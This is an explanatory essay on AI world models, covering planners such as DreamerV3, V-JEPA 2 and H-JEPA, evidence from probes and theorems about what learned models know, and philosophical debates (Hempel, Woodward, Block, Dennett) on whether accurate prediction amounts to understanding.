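Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced DreamerV3 in 2023. It learns games and simulated robot tasks by trying to earn rewards, and it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without copying human players. Its training repeats a cycle:

1. A world model trains on the agent's recorded experience. It learns to predict the next latent, the reward and whether the game continues.
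2. Starting from recorded moments, the world model generates rollouts of 15 steps. A second network, the actor, chooses the actions in them.
3. A third network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow after the rollout ends.
4. The training program adjusts the actor so that it favours actions with a higher predicted total reward.
5. The actor plays the real game for a while, and the new experience joins the training data.

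DreamerV3 therefore does its imagining during training. When it plays, the actor chooses each action directly from the current latent, without a search.

V-JEPA 2 searches every time it acts. To control a robot arm, Meta's researchers added a predictor that takes the arm's movements as input, and trained it on about 62 hours of robot video. The user supplies a photograph of the desired result. If z₀ is the latent of the current camera view, z_g the latent of the photograph and F the predictor, the planner looks for actions a₀, …, a_(H−1) that minimise

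‖ẑ_H − z_g‖₁, where ẑ₀ = z₀ and ẑₜ₊₁ = F(ẑₜ, aₜ).

The planner tries many random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted endings are closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The robot performs only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that planning takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates pixels.

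JEPA Wiki's *World Models and Planning* lists results for real robot arms in two laboratories. The arms picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of attempts in both laboratories, and a box in 80 per cent of attempts in one and 50 per cent in the other. For these tasks, the researchers also supplied photographs of intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup.

This success is consistent with V-JEPA 2's poor results on impossible events and hidden objects. The robot takes a new picture after every action, so it can recover from many mistakes that would ruin a longer prediction.

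### Why planning finds a model's errors

Suppose a model correctly predicts the outcomes of 99.9 per cent of random action sequences but wrongly predicts a perfect result for the rest. A planner that compares 800 random sequences has a 55 per cent chance (1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰) of including at least one mispredicted sequence. It will then choose a mispredicted sequence unless a correctly predicted one also has a perfect result. Researchers call this model exploitation. A planner that repeatedly improves its sequences, as V-JEPA 2's does, can find much rarer errors.

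In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to play a video game based on Doom, in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the player survives by moving left or right. The controller practised only inside a world model trained on recordings of random play. In early attempts, it found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, and sometimes made fireballs disappear as they started to form. These tricks didn't work in the real game.

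To make them harder to find, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the model's "temperature", a setting that makes its predictions more random. The scores are the average number of time steps survived, up to 2,100:

| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

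At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers almost always survived the imagined game but did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which scored 210. At those settings, the model nearly always generated its most likely future, in which monsters rarely fire.

Returning to the real game partly protects DreamerV3 from this. If the actor learns a trick that works only in imagination, the trick earns a low reward in the real game, and the world model then trains on that experience. A planner that relies on a fixed set of recordings gets no such correction, but engineers can restrict its search to actions similar to the recorded ones. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) does this by proposing a set of action sequences in a single pass, keeping them close to recorded behaviour, and choosing the best. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained one network to predict latents and generate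 actions, so that it can score its own proposals. They report 89.7 per cent success on tasks involving contact between objects, up from 28.6 per cent for earlier planners of this type, and planning that was 32 times faster. More accurate prediction and better proposals may each explain part of the gain in success.

### AMI Labs' H-JEPA and its 73 per cent

Long tasks are difficult for these planners because prediction errors accumulate over a rollout. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by Zhang, Terver and colleagues at Meta and several universities, describes a planner that works at more than one timescale. A French Tech Journal summary with the same title (2026) reports that this approach raised a real robot arm's success rate at moving an object from 0 to 70 per cent when the planner had only a photograph of the final result.

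AMI Labs' result comes from a later paper, *H-JEPA* (2026), whose five authors all list the company as an affiliation. H-JEPA stacks several world models, each with its own latent space and predicting twice as far per step as the one below. The top level searches for a coarse route to the goal. The first predicted state on that route becomes a target for the level below, and this repeats down to the level that outputs movements. According to *WARP-JEPA*, the planner at each level starts with 25 to 800 action sequences and improves them in 30 to 90 rounds.

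The headline result is for AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze:

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| One level | 18.0% |
| One level, but measuring distance to the goal in a higher level's latent space | up to 31.3% |
| Two levels | 39.3% |
| Three levels | 73.3% |
| Four levels | 63.3% |

These results are averages over three training runs on 50 tasks. The three-level planner also needed less computation than the one-level planner. The separate latent spaces account for part of the gain, since a three-level planner with a single shared latent space did a little over half as well as H-JEPA. On Push-T, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into place, the three-level planner performed poorly even with the largest computing budget. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the recordings were short, which left the three-level planner with only 58 per cent of the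 training data available to the one-level model.

The paper also covers real robots, but only through DROID, a collection of robot videos. No robot carried out the plans. The researchers instead compared each planned path of the arm with the path that a human operator had chosen:

fidelity = [d(still, expert) − d(plan, expert)] / d(still, expert),

where d is a distance between two paths and "still" means that the arm doesn't move. An arm that stays still scores 0 per cent, and one that follows the operator exactly scores 100.

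A model trained only to predict the next latent scored zero on this measure. The room, lighting and objects change from one DROID video to the next but stay much the same within each video. A network can therefore keep its prediction error low by encoding the room and leaving out the arm, whose movements are harder to predict. To prevent this, the researchers added a second training task, in which the network infers the robot's action from two successive latents. The plans were then much better than standing still, and a second level improved them further. H-JEPA has not been tested on a physical robot.

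### Whether realistic pictures or low errors lead to success

The DROID result shows that a model can predict its own latents well and still be useless for planning. AntMaze gives another reason not to rely on prediction error, because the robot's success rate rose while the error stayed the same. The researchers changed only how they measured distance to the goal, using a higher level's latent space. In the lowest level's latent space, most places in the maze were about equally far from the goal, so the distances gave the planner little guidance.

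Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom results also suggest that a less accurate model can be more useful for training an agent. At a temperature of 1.00, the model samples from the probabilities it has learned. Raising the temperature to 1.15 makes its predictions noisier. The noisier model produced the better player, but scores varied so widely between games that the difference is uncertain.

Visual quality is no better a guide to how well a model supports planning. The higher levels of H-JEPA discard the position of the robot's legs, so pictures reconstructed from them look less exact, yet planning with those levels works better. World-in-World, a 2025 benchmark, tested agents that used video generators to plan in simulated environments. It found that visual quality alone didn't guarantee success, and that how well the generated video followed the chosen actions mattered more.

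Success at a task doesn't show that a model predicts accurately, either. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) object that researchers usually judge world models by the rewards an agent earns and leave the predictions largely unexamined. They trained DreamerV3's world model and three other designs on randomly collected recordings, gave them the full state instead of images, and compared 90-step rollouts. DreamerV3's model had the largest error on 7 of the 11 tasks they list. For a spinning object, its squared error was 341.6, compared with 0.632 for a network designed to learn equations of motion.

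DreamerV3 trains its actor on rollouts of only 15 steps, so it may not need accurate predictions 90 steps ahead. Since Li and colleagues didn't train any agents, their results don't show whether the more accurate models would have produced better agents.

### A quantity that the model's own dynamics conserve

If neither low error nor success at a task shows what a model has learned, researchers can look inside it. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained DreamerV3's world model on videos of a simulated pendulum with no friction. The energy of such a pendulum stays constant:

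E = θ̇²/6 + 5 cos θ,

where θ is its angle from upright and θ̇ is how fast the angle changes.

Fitting a probe for energy would prove little, as Bao shows. Six untrained networks with random connections contained functions of their latents that correlated with energy at between 0.17 and 0.91. A random network can preserve enough information about angle and speed for the probe itself to calculate the energy.

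Bao's alternative looks for a quantity that the model itself keeps nearly constant. It searches through polynomials C of the latent for those with a low value of

ratio(C) = average variance of C within a video / total variance of C.

A quantity that stays at 3 throughout one video and at 5 throughout another has a ratio of 0, while one that varies as much within each video as across all of them has a ratio near 1. Among the best candidates, the search favours those that fit the model's own one-step predictions. It never uses the true angle, speed or energy.

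In three separately trained models, the search found quantities that correlated with energy at 0.967 to 0.975. As a control, Bao trained three more models on a pendulum that gradually loses energy, where no such constant exists. On held-out videos, the lowest ratios the search found in these models were 0.983 to 0.994, compared with 0.003 to 0.012 in the frictionless ones. So the search doesn't find a conserved quantity in every trained network.

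When the frictionless models generated rollouts without seeing new frames, the recovered quantity drifted. Bao corrected the drift at every step by moving the latent z back towards the starting value C₀:

z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C(z) / ‖∇C(z)‖²,

where ∇C is the direction in which C increases fastest and α sets the strength of the correction. This reduced the error of 50-step predictions in all three models, by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 per cent. This is the same kind of test as the editing experiments on Othello-GPT.

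The same correction with randomly chosen polynomials increased the error by a median of 53.9 per cent. But this is a weak comparison, because most random polynomials should change as the pendulum swings, so holding them constant pushes the model away from the correct state. Even so, in one of the three models, 3 of the 20 random polynomials reduced the error more than the recovered quantity did, and the best reduced it by 21.9 per cent. Bao also used the same 52 videos to fit the quantity and to test the correction. The experiment is good evidence that these models learned something close to conservation of energy, but drift in the recovered quantity explains only a small part of their errors.

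### Readable but unused in POKEWORLD

A model can also encode a physical quantity and ignore it when it predicts. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulated environment called POKEWORLD to test for this. A robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, stiffness and drag, which slows them down. The researchers compared what a linear probe could read with how the model's forecasts depended on the same quantity:

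S = change in the forecast per unit of the quantity / change in the true outcome per unit.

S is 1 if the forecast depends on the quantity as the physics does, 0 if it does not depend on the quantity, and negative if it changes in the wrong direction when the quantity changes.

A linear probe could read drag only weakly from one model's latents, but in that model's forecasts, free glides became shorter as drag increased, at almost exactly the right rate (S = 1.04). The probe may have missed information stored in another form, as the first probes of Othello-GPT did. In another model, a probe could read drag almost perfectly, but the forecast glides became longer as drag increased.

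That second model had trained on extra targets designed to make the hidden quantities easier to read. The results for mass compare it with the same model without those targets:

| | Without extra targets | With extra targets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for mass (R²) | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Dependence of a push's predicted effect on mass (S) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Error in a push's predicted effect (1 = predicting no effect) | 0.68 | 0.72 |

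Mass became much easier to read, but the predicted effect of a push didn't improve. The researchers then kept this model's latents fixed and trained new output networks. An output network trained on the difference between the effects of two actions had an error of 0.19, compared with 0.34 for one trained to predict future latents. The latents already contained useful information that the output network hadn't learned to use through ordinary prediction training.

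The prediction targets also affected what a model encoded. Probes could not recover stiffness from networks that received touch readings but weren't trained to predict them, whereas networks trained to predict them reached an R² of 0.50. Stiffness barely changes how an object moves, so encoding it barely helps a network predict future images. On recordings from a real robot, a probe could recover the current force from an untrained network with an R² of 0.91. The R² fell below zero after training on visual targets alone, but was 0.88 when the targets included force.

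Tan and colleagues conclude that neither a good probe reading nor accurate prediction of recorded sequences showed how well their models would predict the effect of a new action. They tested small models in a two-dimensional environment, so larger models may behave differently. No one has run a comparable test on the orbit networks from which a probe could read the force.

### Recovering a causal model from an agent's bets

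Two theorems instead start with an agent that does well and show that its behaviour reveals a model of its environment.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved the earlier theorem in 2024. They consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a bet, and keeps doing nearly as well as possible when someone changes how the environment works. They proved that someone who knows the agent's decisions under enough such changes can work out a causal model of the variables that affect its reward.

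The earlier example of A and B shows how. Someone sets A to 1, and the agent bets on whether B will be 0 or 1. Let p be P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)), which is 1 if A causes B and 0.5 if a hidden coin sets both. Now the experimenter announces that, with probability q, she will instead force B to be 0. The chance that B is 1 becomes (1 − q)p, so a good bettor switches from 1 to 0 when

(1 − q)p = 0.5.

If A causes B, the agent should switch bets at q = 0.5. If a hidden coin sets both, the agent should bet on 0 as soon as q is above 0. The switching point therefore reveals p, which no number of passive observations could. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

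### Recovering a predictive model from an agent's goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act over many steps and pursue many goals. They make the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other.
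- The probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.
- The agent follows a fixed rule, called a policy, that maps its history and its current goal to an action without any randomness.
- For every goal with up to n stages, the agent succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability.

Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and P̂ the estimate that someone can extract from the policy. For n greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that

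|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The extraction method gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a hard shove spills a full mug with probability 0.3. A robot must shove a full mug 100 times and choose one of two targets: at most k spills, or more than k spills. Each target requires a different first action, so the robot's first action reveals its choice. An ideal robot chooses "more than k" up to k = 29 and "at most k" from k = 30, which gives an estimate of 30/100 for the spill probability. A robot that is only required to reach 80 per cent of the best possible success rate could choose wrongly only at k = 29 or k = 30.

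For a transition with P = 0.5, the bound gives:

| Stages n | Shortfall δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |

Even an agent that reaches only half the best possible success rate must therefore have an accurate model if it does so on long enough goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 51, the error can be as large as 0.006, six times the probability, so a competent agent may have a very poor model of rare accidents.

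Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents whose goals depend only on the immediate outcome of their next action. To choose the best single push, a robot has to identify the push most likely to work, but it doesn't have to estimate the probability that the push will work.

### Objections to the assumptions

The 2025 proof depends heavily on goals such as judging whether 100 shoves will cause more than 29 spills, which is not what most people mean when they call a robot capable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) points out that an agent can achieve such goals by telling which of two events is more likely, without moving intelligently around its world. That skill is already close to knowing the probabilities, so the step from competence to a model is smaller than it sounds. Richens and colleagues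 suspect that many other sets of goals would also be enough, and the 2026 paper shows that goals with only two stages can be enough.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which is false in most real settings, including a kitchen with opaque mugs. The 2026 paper extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, although randomness makes the estimate less accurate. It also describes a case where extraction is impossible. If every state looks the same to the agent, the same policy can be best whatever the transition probabilities are, so they can't be inferred from the policy.

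No real agent comes close to the best possible result on every long goal, but extracting accurate probabilities from an agent may not require this. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee empty, but the extracted probabilities were still accurate on average. They became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

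The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. It doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, or that a probe could read them from the agent's latents.

The 2024 theorem is more demanding in other ways. It assumes that the agent's decision can't affect the variables that determine its reward, just as a bet on a coin toss doesn't affect the coin, so it doesn't cover a robot that moves objects around. The agent must also respond well when someone sets individual variables from outside, which is close to asking it interventional questions directly.

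In return, the 2024 result recovers more than transition probabilities. Someone with only those probabilities may know that a car's brakes and brake light come on together without knowing which causes which. That is enough for planning as long as the car is unchanged. An agent that must also cope with a disconnected brake light needs to know that the brakes will still stop the car.

### Why accurate prediction doesn't guarantee competence

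Both theorems show that broad competence implies a predictive model, but the converse doesn't hold. A model that was accurate for every action in every state would be enough for an ideal planner. But held-out tests cover only situations like the recorded ones, and a planner can reach situations unlike these, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did. Even with an accurate model, an agent needs a good search method and a sensible measure of progress towards its goal.

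An agent can also contain a good model and still fail because it plans badly. Richens and colleagues note that their method might miss the model in such a case, while a probe could find it. The theorems also require success at more than one kind of task. Moving cups and boxes in two laboratories is useful evidence about V-JEPA 2's short-term predictions, but these tasks are a tiny part of the range of goals that the 2025 theorem requires for inferring a general model of the robot's world.

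## Would passing every test amount to understanding?

No model in the earlier cases passed every test that researchers gave it. Even if one did, and predicted correctly after any intervention in its environment, philosophers would disagree about whether it understood that environment, because they have different ideas of what understanding is.

### Explanation and prediction

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explanations and predictions have the same structure. In both, someone combines general laws with the conditions at the time and deduces that an event occurs. The deduction is an explanation if the event has already happened and a prediction if it hasn't. Hempel later held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

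The best-known counterexamples concern predictions that explain nothing. A falling barometer lets a sailor predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. A defender of Hempel could answer that barometers sometimes fall without a storm, so no strict law connects the two. The flagpole, an example usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, is harder to dismiss because the geometry is exact. When the Sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length

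L = h / tan θ.

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Anyone who knows the angle can deduce either length from the other, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length, not the other way round.

Interventions reveal the difference. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow to 8 metres, but shortening the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole as it was. James Woodward based a theory of explanation on this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have changed if the factors behind it had been different. Explanations that cover a wider range of changes are deeper, so Newton's law of gravitation is a deeper explanation than Kepler's ellipses.

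The imagined model comes close to understanding in Woodward's sense, since it always correctly predicts the effect of a change. It might still not show why a particular mug spilled, which is a question on Pearl's counterfactual level. It also predicts only one case at a time, so the person using it has to put the explanation together. To find out that the strength of a push matters and the mug's colour doesn't, they have to rerun the scene with a gentler push, then with another colour, and compare the results.

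### Theories that people can use

According to Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, provided the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence. A theory is intelligible to scientists if it has qualities that help them use it, so the same theory may be intelligible to one group and not to another. One sign of intelligibility is that scientists can see roughly what follows from the theory without calculating. For example, someone who pictures a gas as particles hitting the walls of a container can see that heating the gas will make the particles move faster and raise the pressure.

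In 2005 de Regt and Dennis Dieks imagined an oracle whose predictions always come true. Scientists who consulted it would have perfect predictions but no understanding, because they couldn't see how it made them. A perfect but opaque world model would leave its users in the same position. The argument doesn't rule out understanding in a system that can state a theory and use it, which language models can at least attempt.

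Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, published the results of such an attempt in July. The test used imaginary worlds where the usual textbook answers are wrong:

1. A language model reads 10 to 12 everyday observations from one of these worlds and proposes rules that account for them.
2. It rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them.
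3. It uses the rewritten rules to predict what will happen in new situations.
4. It reviews its own work for errors.

Each step ran in a new session that received only the written results of earlier steps. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had five trials per world.

| World | Main rule | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A steady push gives a steady speed, not an acceleration | 6 of 15 |
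| Aristotelian mechanics | Heavier things fall faster, and pushed things stop when the pushing stops | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent a second | 0 of 15 |

In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. All 60 had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. For example, if a spring's swing starts at 10 centimetres and shrinks by 1 per cent a second, it should be about 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A model that applies the 1 per cent loss to the spring's energy instead will predict about 6 centimetres, because the energy is proportional to the square of the swing. Zhang found that most of the wrong sizes came from falling back on ordinary physics in this way.

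De Regt counts predicting the direction of a change without calculating as a sign of understanding. But everything measured in Decay World shrinks, so a model could probably get the direction right by always predicting a decrease. The errors in size are more informative, and they suggest that the models could state an unfamiliar rule but did not apply it consistently.

The pass rates are harder to interpret. A trial failed if the model used a forbidden word such as "energy", even to deny that it applied. Zhang attributes Gemini's four first-step failures in the F = mv world to a return to F = ma. Yet in three of those four trials, Gemini's predictions from its own rules passed. F = ma would have given different numbers, so the rules were probably closer to F = mv than the verdicts suggest. The models reviewed their own work poorly in all three worlds. In 22 of the 30 trials with an error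 in the first three steps, the model reported none.

### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that even a perfect world model could lack human understanding. They use "world model" to mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They claim only that having such a representation isn't enough for understanding, not that AI systems can't understand. They support this with three cases from earlier writers.

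The first comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that stand up again after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. The falling dominoes set off tests for possible factors. If any test finds one, a row called the divisor stretch falls. For 641, that row never falls. A model that tracks every domino can trace this to a neighbouring domino that didn't fall, and so on back to the start. Gupta and Pruthi say this misses the real explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

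Primality explains why the divisor stretch will also stay up for 643 and why any other correctly built machine will give the same result, which a list of falling dominoes doesn't. But primality explains the outcome only while the machine works. If a domino is missing from the test for divisibility by 2, the machine may classify 4 as prime. Someone could predict this mistake by tracking the dominoes, but not by knowing only what the machine is for. A full understanding of the machine would include both descriptions.

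The second case concerns mathematical proofs. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi use Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime one greater than a multiple of 4 is the sum of two squares. For such a prime p, the proof considers all sets of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which

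x² + 4yz = p.

For p = 13, the solutions of x² + 4yz = p in positive whole numbers (x, y, z) are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule that pairs up all the solutions except one, so their number must be odd. Swapping y and z also pairs up solutions, and since their number is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged. In that solution y equals z, so p = x² + (2y)². For p = 13, that solution is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

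A reader can check all this without seeing why anyone would think of that equation or that pairing rule. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that a world model of the proof would only verify it. This is a fair criticism of a model of which steps are allowed. The rules of logic permit many next lines, just as the rules of Othello permit many next moves, and Othello-GPT learned from random games which moves were legal, not which were good. A system that searched for proofs would also need some measure of which lines lead towards the goal, which is part of what Poincaré wanted. He also wanted abilities such as identifying the key step and outlining the strategy, which Gupta and Pruthi take from the philosopher Jeremy Avigad. Researchers can test for these abilities, so the example is a reason to add tests but doesn't show that tests must miss understanding.

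The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom. Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump to a lower one. The light has frequency

ν = (E_outer − E_inner) / h,

where the two energies belong to the orbits and h is Planck's constant. Karl Popper argued that nobody understands this theory without knowing the problem it was meant to solve, which was why atoms emit light only at sharply separated frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi infer that simulating the jumps is not enough.

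However, Popper was writing about understanding a theory, whereas a world model of atoms represents the atoms themselves. A simulation that included the emitted light could show how the frequencies would change if the orbits had different energies. It would leave out Bohr's reasons for proposing the orbits, but those belong to the history of physics. Physicists now understand hydrogen better than Bohr did, using a theory that has no orbits, and a student could learn that theory without knowing what had puzzled Bohr.

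One could reply to all three cases that a world model can include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states can include anything, the claim that understanding consists of a world model can never be wrong. That is a good objection to the general claim, but claims about a particular network can still be tested. If a network represents primality, a probe should find that representation for numbers outside the training data, and changing the representation should change which row the network predicts will fall.

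### Block's machine and the table nobody could build

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent. Its programmers list every hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start that way, picks one at random and types the next line. It can answer anything sensibly, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its processing is so simple. He says it would be no more intelligent if the list had come about by accident.

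A similar table could list the correct prediction for every possible sequence of observations and actions. It would pass every intervention test, so the supposition at the start of this section doesn't rule it out.

One reply is that nobody could build such a table. Block calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation has 100 of them, the table needs about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. The same reasoning applies to learned world models. A robot that chooses between 10 pushes at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, while the orbit transformer had about 10⁸ parameters. A network of that size couldn't store a separate answer for every sequence, so to predict them all correctly, it would have to compute the answers from something more compact.

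Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Anyone who objects that the table could not be built also concedes his main point. If good behaviour indicates intelligence only because no table could produce it, then behaviour is evidence about the inner process, and the inner process matters. Dennett proposed adding to the behavioural definition the condition that the system must produce its responses without an exponential explosion of search. Block points out that this is a requirement on the system's inner workings. The requirement is weak, because it excludes an enormous table but might allow a large collection of local rules like those in Othello-GPT.

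Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects this conclusion in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. For example, it can't discuss anything that happened after its programmers finished. Block replies that the machine could imitate someone who hasn't heard the news, such as Robinson Crusoe. In any case, a table that predicted correctly in every situation would have no such gap.

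### Understanding in degrees

The table is easy to build for a small enough task. On a clock with 113 hours, there are only 113² = 12,769 sums of two numbers. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of these sums. It first memorised them, then after much more training learned to answer the rest. The researchers found that it added using sines and cosines. A table of all 12,769 answers would give the same outputs, so anyone who thinks that only the transformer has learned to add must point to how it computes the answers.

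In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz describe three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, a network has an internal feature that connects different appearances of the same thing. At the next, it connects such features to represent facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. At the highest, it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact mechanism, such as the one for clock addition. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that several mechanisms can work in parallel, so a network may understand a task in this sense and still use shortcuts to answer some questions.

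In 2024 de Regt and three colleagues proposed a scale based on behaviour alone. It rises from recalling information, to giving explanations, to working out how things would be different in other circumstances. Block's table could reach the top of this scale but not the top of Beckmann and Queloz's. A perfect video model would be hard to place on the behavioural scale, because it could show what would happen in other circumstances but could not give an explanation, and a single grade would hide that difference.

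### Dennett's Martians

Block also describes a computer that uses no table. Instead, it calculates how a person will respond to sensory input from the position, velocity and charge of every particle in their body. Simulating another year takes more of the same calculation, so a ban on exponential search might not exclude it. Block thinks this computer wouldn't be intelligent either, but admits his argument is incomplete. The computer would be a perfect world model of one person, but none of its variables would represent what that person wants.

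Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, asks what a predictor of this kind would miss. He distinguishes three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. From the physical stance, people use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume it will work as designed, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, they treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance really has beliefs.

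He then imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. In one story, a Martian competes with an Earthling who overhears a woman on the telephone asking her husband, who is coming home early with his boss, to buy some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after an enormous calculation. The Earthling's success "would look like magic" to anyone without the intentional strategy (quoted in Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*). According to Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Martians who never saw people as having beliefs and desires would miss "something perfectly objective", the patterns in human behaviour.

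Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing everything, whether or not anyone has found that description. Listing every dot in a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular stripes except for nine errors, a shorter description gives the stripes and the positions of the errors, at about 10 bits each. His larger example is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life. Someone could predict its next move by calculating the state of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or by looking for a good chess move. The second method is vastly quicker but riskier, because the program may play badly.

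By this definition, the Martians can ignore beliefs and desires without losing accuracy, but they miss a shorter description and the generalisations that come with it. In Dennett's example, a stockbroker orders shares by telephone. The Martians can predict every finger movement in the dialling, but they may not notice that many other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

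Unlike the Martians, who see every particle, a learned model receives only a few camera frames or a record of choices, and it has limited computing power. To predict correctly what an agent will do after someone moves a cup, whether or not the agent was watching, it must distinguish agents with different goals and different information wherever these lead to different actions. It could do this with one internal variable for the goal or with thousands of separate rules about cups, doors and directions. The data may also contain more than one real pattern. Dennett describes two people who bet successfully on the same data, one using a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. A model such as Centaur could likewise predict choices using regularities that psychologists have no name for.

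*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter condition, that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Researchers could apply this condition to a network by changing the activity that seems to encode an agent's goal, then checking whether the network's predictions about the agent's walking, reaching and requests for help all change. If only the prediction about walking changes, the network probably has a rule about walking rather than a general representation of the goal.
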